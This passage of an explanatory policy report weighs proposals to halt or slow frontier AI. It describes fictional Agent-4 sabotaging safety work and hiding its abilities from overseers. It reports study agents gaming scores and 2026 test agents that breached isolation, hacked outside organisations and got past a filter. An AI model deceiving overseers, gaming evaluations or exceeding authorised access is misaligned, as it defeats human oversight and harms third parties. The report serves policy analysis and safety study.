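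A summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes the test differently, as covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Under that wording, the ban would also cover human-level AI, and a prosecutor could argue that it covers some existing models. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the House bill's definition as AI that surpasses human ability across most fields, which is closer to the press release. A ban with that definition has a clearer target, but it lets developers get closer to the danger once the pause ends.

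The pause relies on a compute limit instead. The Standard reports that the pause would generally apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune (train further for a particular purpose) such a system, and companies could not deploy any they had not yet released. The limit is ten times the one in the draft treaty, so a company could still train a new model as large as DeepSeek-R1.

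The secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the limit each year. That is sensible because efficiency gains quickly weaken such limits, but to offset gains of 3x a year, the secretary would have to cut the limit by two-thirds annually. The sponsors' summary lists no general restriction on research into training methods, so much would depend on those yearly decisions. The bill does address using AI to speed up AI research. It would restrict systems that could help create superintelligence, and Casar told reporters that it targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. It would also prohibit using AI to design nuclear or biological weapons.

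The new department would monitor the most advanced systems from development onwards and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as getting round a shutdown command. Companies that broke the ban or the pause would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves the company. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry.

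These penalties would give executives a strong reason to obey a rule they could understand in advance. A company can calculate before a training run whether it will use 10²⁵ operations, but it may learn only after training whether a model exceeds human ability in most fields. The department's duties include supervising the destruction of any superintelligence, but a system that could disempower humanity might prevent officials from destroying it. So in practice, the ban would depend on the department stopping weaker systems early enough.

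The pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had put its safety rules in place. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) adds that advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. Unlike the exit condition in the draft treaty, this one depends on the government setting up the department rather than on researchers solving alignment. An administration could therefore end the pause early by filling the posts quickly and writing weak rules, or prolong it, even unintentionally, by neglecting the department.

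The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use tools such as export controls, but it could not bind developers in other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about everyone else, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. These are rough estimates of the time to reach today's frontier, and nobody knows how much longer superintelligence would take after that.

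The Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Neither has become law, and the Los Angeles Times considered them unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. If they have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, they will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

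### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei opposes a halt, but he asked for steadily stronger rules during 2026. *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026) reports that in June he called for mandatory testing and a legal power to block or reverse the release of models that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

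That essay proposed three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's, democratic governments and the industry would together control the pace of AI, and the United States would seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* describes a system of checkpoints that Amodei thought might control that pace. When a model reached a defined level of ability, its developer would have to show evidence of specific safety properties before developing it further or deploying it.

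*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law built on five principles, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes in detail. The law would apply only to the companies building the most advanced models. They would have to assess a new model's alignment, monitoring and security whenever they started to train it or use it internally, as well as before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine it for biological, cybersecurity, loss-of-control and national security risks. Regulators could block its training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.

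Every such company would have to host evaluators with employee-like access, similar to bank supervisors. To limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop its next frontier models, though it could use the model for safety work during that time. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Finally, regulators could stop a company from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to limits on compute, but does not specify the thresholds.

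Basing the limit on ability instead of compute would solve the problem of erosion. A dangerous ability remains dangerous however little compute it takes to produce, so regulators wouldn't have to keep revising the limit as methods improved. But they can measure an ability reliably only once a model has it, and only if their tests work. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can yet predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities, and that governments must act before anyone has trained one. Amodei's answer is to assess risk before and during training. That is enough only if developers can forecast well what a larger run will produce, so a cautious regulator might use compute as an early warning and ability as the final test.

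The waiting period would delay research by less than its full length, because the company could keep using its previous model. Suppose the new model would have made research twice as fast. In 90 days the company does work that would have taken 45 days with the new model, so it loses 45 days. If the new model would have made research only 25% faster, it loses 18 days. In full recursive self-improvement, where a model builds its successor without human involvement, the new model might be many times faster, and the company would lose nearly all of the 90 days. The rule would therefore have the greatest effect where Amodei is most worried. But it applies only to a "much more capable" model, so a company might avoid the wait by releasing a series of slightly better ones unless the law counted their combined improvement.

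Anthropic has voluntarily begun a much weaker version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström says he thinks the 14-day offer is almost absurdly small. He had earlier compared the industry to a driver going at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The driver needed to stop, and he had read the September essay as a proposal to slow down to 50 km/h. He now thinks 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations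 of models would follow once recursive self-improvement took off. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks at most, while waits of 60 to 90 days, as in Amodei's proposed law, would add up to roughly 12 to 18 months. That difference is large enough that the criticism of Anthropic's own promise applies only partly to the law, but Häggström's demand for a full stop applies to both.

Casar made a similar objection on the day the essay appeared. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes his reply that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" and reports that AI safety experts thought the plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. The outline does not permanently forbid superintelligence, so a company that satisfied the regulator at each checkpoint could go on to build it.

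Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is more worried that the rules would not be properly enforced. He supports compulsory risk reports with independent audits, but asks who would do the auditing and who would decide whether a report was good enough. He doesn't know how to write the requirement so that a company like Meta or xAI could not game it. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law and kept a separate policy for its real decisions. He also reports that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A government could answer some of these criticisms with a well-staffed regulator willing to block a training run. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stricter laws, and that obeying a federal law should not protect a company from being sued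 for the harm it causes.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz notes that the first reason seems to concern a pause that China doesn't join, and he wants Amodei to say whether he would support one that included every relevant party. The draft treaty is an attempt at such a pause, so someone whose only objection was China could support it. The deeper disagreement is over whether companies can build powerful AI safely. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts they can without explaining why. Amodei also has a commercial interest in continued development, since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, although he is asking for rules that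 would restrict his own company.

Amodei's outline could become a strong policy response as defined here, because it would be binding and would let the government stop a training run. It could slow the most dangerous development a great deal if its thresholds were strict, but if they were lenient it would mostly require companies to document what they already planned to do.

### Four strategies for a government

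A government choosing between these measures is also choosing a broader strategy. Barnett and Scher compare four, and favour the first.

| Strategy | What happens to the most dangerous AI development | Who restrains it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated halt | It stops worldwide | Governments acting together | Secret projects, or states that refuse to join |
| US national project | It speeds up under government control | The US government restrains rivals but not itself | Loss of control, war or lasting authoritarian rule |
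| Light regulation | It continues inside competing companies | Mainly the companies | Loss of control, misuse, or a race between states |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | It stays slow in every major power | Each power restrains the others | Hidden projects, or an attack that starts a war |

The draft treaty is a full version of the first strategy. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would carry out one country's share of it and leave the rest to diplomacy. Amodei's outline falls between a halt and light regulation, because companies would keep competing but a regulator could stop them at particular points. Current federal policy is much closer to light regulation. According to The Standard, Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing for new models before release, although it includes some measures against national security risks.

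Supporters of light regulation often hope that society can adapt to each new danger by building defences, as it does with most technologies. Scher and colleagues welcome better defences but do not think they will be enough. Some attacks, perhaps including those with biological weapons, may be cheap to carry out and extremely hard to defend against. Even where defenders might eventually win, as in cybersecurity, attackers could get the new AI systems first and do great damage before anyone fixed the weak points. Superintelligence might also make new kinds of weapon possible.

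A national project would give the government direct control over the most dangerous development, and so in principle the power to stop it. But officials would face pressure not to use that power while a rival was close behind. The bill and Amodei's outline would keep the regulator separate from the people building the systems.

One advantage of threatening sabotage is that states do not have to trust each other. But each side must be able to see what the other is building and have something it can attack, which is easiest while dangerous AI requires huge data centres. Efficiency gains would weaken this strategy too, because smaller projects are easier to hide. These gains might also make war more likely, since a government that expected to lose sight of its rival's work would have a reason to strike early.

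Governments can start without committing to a complete strategy. Scher and colleagues describe a staged version of their treaty that begins with openness and confidence-building between states and adds restrictions as political support grows. Many of the early steps would also be useful under Amodei's plan. A regulator that knew where the large chip clusters were and had trained staff inside the leading companies could enforce a speed limit, and would be much better prepared to enforce a halt if the government later ordered one.

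## Would slowing AI development give enough time to make it safe?

A temporary halt or slowdown averts a catastrophe only if something changes while it lasts. If companies go back to building the same systems with the same methods once it ends, they will run the same risk later. The usual hope is that researchers will make enough progress on alignment, but institutions could also improve. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, suggests using a period of slower development to make either models safer or society more resilient. The alternative is a permanent limit, such as the ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Casar propose. That needs no scientific breakthrough, but every later government would have to keep it.

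### What a delay is worth

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if development goes ahead today, and safety work halves that risk every two years. A two-year delay would then cut the risk to 10%. If safety work takes ten years to halve the risk, the same delay would cut it only to about 17%. In general, a risk R that halves every h years falls to R × 2^(−t/h) after a delay of t years.

| Delay | Risk halves every 2 years | Every 5 years | Every 10 years |
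|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 16.8% | 18.7% | 19.3% |
| 2 years | 10% | 15.2% | 17.4% |
| 10 years | 0.6% | 5% | 10% |
| 25 years | under 0.01% | 0.6% | 3.5% |

Nobody has measured the halving time, and it may not be constant. Researchers might make no progress for years and then find a method that works, or they might solve the easy problems and get stuck on the rest. The table still helps explain why people who agree on the size of the danger can disagree about policy. Someone who expects the risk to halve every two years can hope to get it below 1% in about nine years, while someone who expects it to halve every ten years would have to wait about 43 and may prefer a permanent ban.

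Some strategies give far less time than any of these. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a speaker who worked on MIRI's draft treaty argues that alignment might need a lot of time, but that racing ahead of China for a while gives only a couple of months. Even at the fastest rate in the table, two months would leave a risk of nearly 19%.

### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

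The best-known story of a successful slowdown also involves very little delay. The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, published *AI 2027*, which has two endings, in April 2025. In both, the fictional American company OpenBrain has built Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind.

Agent-4's training has given it goals its makers did not intend. An older model, Agent-3, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some safety tasks, which suggests that Agent-4 has been sabotaging that work. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the press. The public is furious, and the White House sets up a committee of officials and company executives to oversee OpenBrain. In one ending, the company races on and humanity dies out. In the other, the committee votes 6–4 to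 slow down.

OpenBrain first locks the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, so they have to write to each other in English, which weaker models can check. It brings in several dozen outside safety researchers, who question isolated copies about Agent-4's research and catch them in contradictory lies. The researchers discover that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to read the inner workings of AI systems and was hiding this so that it could pass its own goals on to the next system. The company shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to older models.

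The researchers then build Safer-1, which reasons in plain English. It speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Its goals are still wrong, but people can read its reasoning and would notice it plotting. The researchers try different training methods, read the results, and find one that instils the right goals. They use it to train Safer-2, which is ready in January 2028. Safer-2 helps them build Safer-3, and in April Safer-3 designs Safer-4, a superintelligence.

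Meanwhile, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to effectively shut down the AI projects of five trailing American companies. OpenBrain buys most of their computers, which raises its share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%. Treaty talks with China fail in December 2027, and the president later decides to race for victory. The rivalry ends only because DeepCent's system, whose goals are also wrong, secretly offers Safer-4 a bargain. The two systems design a treaty, and both countries begin switching to chips that can run only an AI built to enforce the treaty.

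So humanity survives because the safety team catches Agent-4 in time, the new training method works, and the Chinese system prefers a deal to a war. The government's part hardly fits the definition of a strong policy response, since it stops five companies and gives their computers to a sixth. The slowdown also delays superintelligence by only about four months, from December 2027 in the racing ending to April 2028 in this one. Researchers have about six months between the vote and Safer-4. To cut a 20% risk to 1% in that time, they would have to halve it roughly every six weeks. This is believable only because AI systems do most of the research in the story. Even then, some of the safety team beg for more time, because AI systems wrote most of the tests that Safer-4 passed.

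The authors warn against treating the ending as a plan. They say it makes optimistic technical assumptions about alignment and that they do not endorse many of the choices in it. They started from a difficult situation and wrote the path they thought most likely to leave humans in control. They had also tried an ending closer to their own views, in which both countries stop, sign a treaty and take anywhere from one year to 20 or more to solve alignment, but found it hard to make realistic.

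### Testing a policy by writing its story

That difficulty can be useful. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that anyone proposing a policy should try to write a plausible story in which that policy makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next, and whether each government and company is acting in its own best interests.

Many proposals fail early when written out as scenarios. A plan to "beat China" usually ends at victory, without explaining what the winner does with a one-year lead. A law making companies liable for harm might have prevented some risky releases, but it offers little help once OpenBrain must choose between trusting Agent-4 and losing its lead. Retraining programmes for displaced workers depend on there being enough jobs AI cannot do. The method's inventors also used it to find a mistake of their own. While writing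 a story in which the United States and China agree to pause, they realised that much of the technology for checking such an agreement did not exist. They added a crash programme to the story to develop it, and changed their current priorities as well.

Anyone who applies the test to a plain two-year pause has to say what happens when the pause ends. They could answer that companies resume development using safety methods discovered during the pause, but they would then have to describe those methods or explain why two years would be enough to find them.

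A story describes only one possible future, and writing it in detail can make the author too confident in it. The AI Futures Project therefore treats the scenario test as a minimum requirement, like asking a builder to submit a blueprint before bidding for a contract. One reader objected that leaders such as Donald Trump often ignore their country's incentives. The AI Futures Project replied that relying on such behaviour counts against a plan, but that the plan could still be reasonable if it included an argument for expecting that behaviour. Another reader complained that scenario writers assume, without saying so, that somebody has the authority to order and enforce a pause.

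*AI Scenarios 2030*, from Britain's Government Office for Science, describes five contrasting futures that include no intervention by the UK government, so officials can test a policy against all of them. This guards against fixing on a single future better than scenario scrutiny does. But scenario scrutiny requires an explanation of how a policy leads to safety, and a policy could do tolerably well in all five futures without one.

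### Ten years instead of four months

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published its own recommendation as a scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Larsen, a co-author, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that he wanted development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the plan, explains it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments set a common ceiling on what AI systems can do and raise it together. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the most brilliant humans. Companies keep these systems in guarded data centres, where AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything they do. The plan assumes that the systems are too weak to escape, but not that they have the right goals.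 The systems then spend years working on alignment.

MIRI's draft treaty would stop AI development much earlier than Plan A, before AI systems could automate AI research. Stopping then avoids relying on powerful systems nobody fully trusts, but it leaves safety research mainly to humans and today's models. Plan A would have a far larger workforce and could study failures that appear only in stronger systems. Whether Plan A is better depends on how much useful safety work AI systems can do, and whether people can tell good work from bad.

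### How fast safety research moves

Some of the most direct evidence comes from an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). In the study, AI agents looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth |
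| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request disguised to get past its safeguards |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | States something it privately knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
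| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor, also an AI model, then checked the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. Each approved method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and a separate program scored the result on three to five tests.

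The score measured how much the training had closed the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. The researchers combined the test scores with a geometric mean, so a method that made no improvement on just one test scored zero overall. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But the agents only reduced these failures and did not eliminate them. In two sets of runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

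For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents needed 6.4 hours on average to do so. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the humans received $150.

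The contest favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which would have done well by luck. The strongest safety researchers at leading companies might also have done better. The study therefore supports using agents to test many ideas cheaply, but it doesn't show that they have better ideas than people.

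A smaller experiment comes closer to what a slowdown would require, because it used a weaker model to help train a stronger one. Over about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

These results suggest that AI could shorten the halving time for failures that people can already define and measure, but the dangers that motivate a halt may be of a different kind. Agents have no test to work against when a failure is new, and some new failures may appear only when a system works alone for days, which makes every experiment slow. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They also did not check whether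 their improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. If the same agents speed up both kinds of research, safety may still fall behind. A slowdown helps most if it restrains capability work but not safety work, as Amodei's proposed waiting period would.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that more time may not solve. Much alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Even if the AI systems doing this research are not trying to deceive anyone, they could make systematic mistakes that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. People would then be confident that an unsafe system was safe. During a halt in AI development, that would be worse than finding no solution, because they would end the halt.

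### Who decides when the halt ends

An exit test therefore has to be hard to pass by mistake. Suppose half the submitted safety methods work, and the test passes 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. About 18% of the methods that pass will be bad. If developers can keep resubmitting a bad method, and each attempt has an independent 20% chance of passing, the method has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Some agents in the Anthropic study tried this. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had rerun an unchanged method in the hope of a better score.

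The proposals put different people in charge of the decision. The coalition in MIRI's draft treaty would look for a record of solved alignment problems, while the US bill would end its pause once a new department had staff and rules. In *AI 2027*, the committee would have tied if one member had voted differently. Under Plan A, the American and Chinese governments raise the ceiling together, and other countries have little say. AI systems gain control over matters such as nuclear weapons only when people are very certain that the systems are aligned, but the systems would have done much of the research behind that judgement. Plan A expresses the hope that people will eventually be able to prove mathematically that a new kind of AI is safe, which would reduce the need to trust the researchers.

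A demand for near-certainty could also turn a temporary halt into a permanent one. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI's researchers reject waiting with only the option to halt later, because they are not confident that the situation will become much clearer before it is too late. If their doubt is warranted, evidence clear enough to justify restarting might never arrive either.

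Alexander is more worried about a halt ending too soon. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but New START was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A government might also have hidden some chips, and any limit on compute becomes less effective as methods improve. He concludes that the two countries in an AI deal should get what they want from it within a decade or two.

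A long halt is less valuable if the agreement behind it might collapse. Suppose safety work halves a 20% risk every five years, and each year there is a 5% chance that the agreement fails and companies resume with whatever safety methods they have. A planned ten-year halt then leaves an average risk of about 7.6%, compared with 5% if the agreement were certain to hold. A planned 25-year halt leaves about 5.5%, compared with 0.6%. The longer halt is still safer, but the extra 15 years remove only about two percentage points of risk, compared with 4.4 if the agreement were certain to hold.

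Alexander adds that a long delay leaves people exposed to other disasters, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, that safe AI might help prevent. If the combined risk of those disasters is 0.2% a year, waiting stops being worthwhile once another year of safety work reduces AI risk by less than 0.2 percentage points. With AI risk starting at 20%, that happens after about 10 years if the risk halves every two years, and after about 28 if it halves every ten.

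Others want more time than Plan A allows. The authors also sketched a Plan S, which aims for more than 25 years, and one of them said in the discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* that it might be better. A commenter preferred to restrict the supply of chips while letting research on methods continue, and thought this could often gain 15 to 30 years. Another suggested using a long halt to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could make the decision. One of the authors doubted that this could reach most of the population even in 60 years and warned that smarter people might build superintelligence faster, but saw other uses for the time, such as improving public understanding and developing reliable lie detectors.

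The rule negotiators choose for handling disagreements affects whether a halt runs too long or ends too early. If the limit stays until both governments agree to raise it, either one can prolong the halt indefinitely, whereas a limit that expires unless both agree to renew it lets either one end the halt by refusing to sign.

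## Do warnings make governments act in time?

A halt or slowdown gains time only once a government orders it. In *AI 2027*, a leaked memo is enough to prompt that order. Many people who worry about AI think real governments will need a warning shot, an incident that does serious damage but stops short of catastrophe. They compare it to the Chernobyl accident, which led to much stricter nuclear safety standards, or to the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which the United States rebuilt its defences against terrorism. Some say they hope for such an incident because they see no other way to get governments to act.

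### Five conditions for a useful warning

An incident can make a government act in time only if it meets five conditions. People outside the company must find out about it. They must be able to trace it to an AI system rather than to an ordinary hacker or a careless employee. It must be bad enough that politicians would face a backlash for doing nothing, but mild enough that the government still functions. It must also come early enough for the government to pass a law and enforce it before a more capable system does something worse.

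A warning must be severe enough to make governments act but mild enough to survive, and meeting one requirement makes the other harder to meet. Suppose a catastrophe does 1,000 times as much harm as the smallest incident that would prompt a government to act. If each tenfold increase in harm makes incidents ten times rarer, only one in 1,000 of the incidents large enough to force action is a catastrophe, so a warning will almost certainly come first. If each tenfold increase only halves their frequency, one in eight is a catastrophe. Both rates are invented, and both calculations assume that large failures are bigger versions of small ones. That would be false of an AI system that behaved well until it was strong enough to overpower humans, the case Sterri and Skjelbred raised.

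Past shocks give some idea of how long a government needs to respond. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the September 11 attacks in 2001. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, Congress took about 11 months to pass the National Defense Education Act, which heavily funded American education. An AI law would also need a regulator with staff and rules. If setting one up took another year, the incident would have to come at least 13 to 23 months or so before the catastrophe.

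A warning can also lead a government to speed up its own research, as Sputnik did. Americans already knew about the Soviet atomic bomb, hydrogen bomb and missile tests, but the satellite alarmed them far more. An AI incident that made American officials more afraid of China might likewise strengthen the case for a national project to build superintelligence first.

An incident can also confirm a fear that has little to do with loss of control. People worry about AI for many reasons, including jobs, children, surveillance and cyberattacks, and a scandal over one of these may lead to a law that does nothing about the others.

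### Leaders whose own lives are at stake

An opposing view holds that governments would act without a disaster if they understood the danger. Politicians could often wait for an accident before acting on other dangers because the accident was unlikely to kill them. An AI system that escaped human control might kill everyone, including them. A leader who understood this would treat it as seriously as a possible war with a rival power. On this view, the main obstacle is that people aren't paying attention, and explanation, public statements by scientists or fairly harmless incidents can all change that. Job losses might also create the political will to restrain AI without any accident.

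Nuclear weapons are the best precedent for this. Governments realised what an atomic bomb could do before anyone had detonated one, and after the Second World War the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament. But they couldn't agree on the details, and neither disarmed. The American officials who grasped the danger early had responded by building a bomb, because they feared Germany would build one first. So a leader may fully believe that AI could kill him and still conclude that his own country should be the one to control it.

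Another objection is that abstract predictions rarely change people's beliefs, while frightening events do. If so, explanation alone will persuade only a minority. Some who accept this objection think persuading the rest doesn't require a real disaster, because vivid fiction or a realistic scenario might have the same effect.

### What forecasters expected in 2023

In spring 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, held a two-day workshop to try to quantify the effect of a warning shot. The institute had recently published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in leading AI development. About 20 people attended the workshop, some of them professional forecasters and others experts on AI technology or policy.

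The organisers first described four possible worlds in 2030. In one, society has deliberately stopped AI from becoming much more capable than GPT-4, and in another, humanity is extinct. The experts listed developments that would push the world towards each outcome, and the organisers matched the 20 or so most important with policies that governments or companies might adopt. Mixed teams then made forecasts, often estimating the chance of a policy both if an incident happened and if it did not.

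| Event | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| US limits on training compute by 2025, if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happens first | 30% |
| US limits on training compute by 2025, if none happens | 10% |
| Compute restrictions by 2027 | 15% |
| Compulsory reporting of large training runs by 2026 | 15% |
| Compulsory software on chips to track their use, by 2028 | 7% |
| Joint promise by three of the largest AI companies to limit development or deployment, before 2027 | 50% |
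| A moderate AI catastrophe by 2030 | 80% |

On these figures, a warning shot triples the chance of compute limits but still leaves a 70% chance that none follow. If the warning shot had a one-in-four chance of happening in time, the overall chance of limits would be 15%.

The figures come from only five or six forecasters per question on average, so one of them changing their mind could shift the median. Metaculus says the forecasts have "low to moderate resilience". The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of an incident. If AI had caused a disaster by 2025, it would probably also have progressed unusually fast, and governments might have been more willing to limit it even without the disaster.

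The threshold for a "moderate catastrophe" was also low. Any disaster counted if it led one senior figure, such as a head of state or cabinet member, from a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly. The 30% is therefore not a forecast for an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, for which participants would presumably have given a higher figure.

The 2025 deadline passed without limits on training compute. But the forecasters were too pessimistic about reporting. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, without a catastrophe to prompt it. Trump later revoked the order, which showed how easily such a measure can be undone.

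### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In July 2026 an incident met several of the five conditions. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and according to OpenAI's incident report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR investigated independently and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

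Anadolu Agency reported on 31 July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, and Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. In a speech reported in Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*, Sanders said the Australian prime minister had revealed that month that an OpenAI agent had hacked into the country's healthcare system. Sanders called it the first known case of a rogue AI system breaching a sovereign government.

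The July attack was therefore public and easy to survive, and its makers had traced it to AI within nine days of its start. But it harmed a technology company rather than the public, and a reader of METR's findings could conclude that OpenAI only needed to isolate its tests better. As Cappelen and colleagues warned, an accident that engineers can fix is unlikely to lead to a ban. Nobody can yet say whether the attack came early enough.

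The companies responded first. On 18 August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training, and the company then paused most other work in which its most capable models used tools. Reuters later reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

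Companies can order such pauses quickly, but they can also end them whenever they like, and outsiders may be unable to check them. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the personal blog Tech Trenches, makes this complaint about Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks to its next main training run. Nobody outside the company saw the original date. Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October disclosed a delay of more than a month to prospective investors before the company presented it to the public as a safety measure. The post accepts that the company probably did move something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November, so the delay did not stop it from selling new products.

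Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* (2026). That is a fair description of what Anthropic might lose, but six weeks would add little to safety. If safety work halves a 20% risk every two years, six weeks would lower the risk to about 19.2%.

### The White House response

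Federal policy had taken shape before the July attack. Trump did not issue a full AI executive order of his own until June 2026, more than 16 months after revoking Biden's, according to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026). That order rules out mandatory licensing, and the test is whether the incidents changed that position.

The warnings became much harder to ignore on 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and Altman and Musk publicly agreed with his concerns. Altman said he would delay OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027 for safety reasons. KIOS's *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (2026) describes the reaction in Washington the next day. Trump said the warnings were exaggerated, though he added that "we can put guardrails". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium,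 arguing that China would overtake the United States, and wanted the companies to lead on safety.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them. He wrote that they should stop pretending they needed permission or that their motives were purely altruistic, since a damaging cyberattack could expose them to huge lawsuits. His suspicion of their motives is reasonable, but a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, which is why Amodei wanted governments involved.

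On 14 September Trump was much harsher, posting that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president and describing a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’* reports that he also called warnings about AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and argued that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Criminal law mostly punishes people after the harm is done, which would be useless after a catastrophe.

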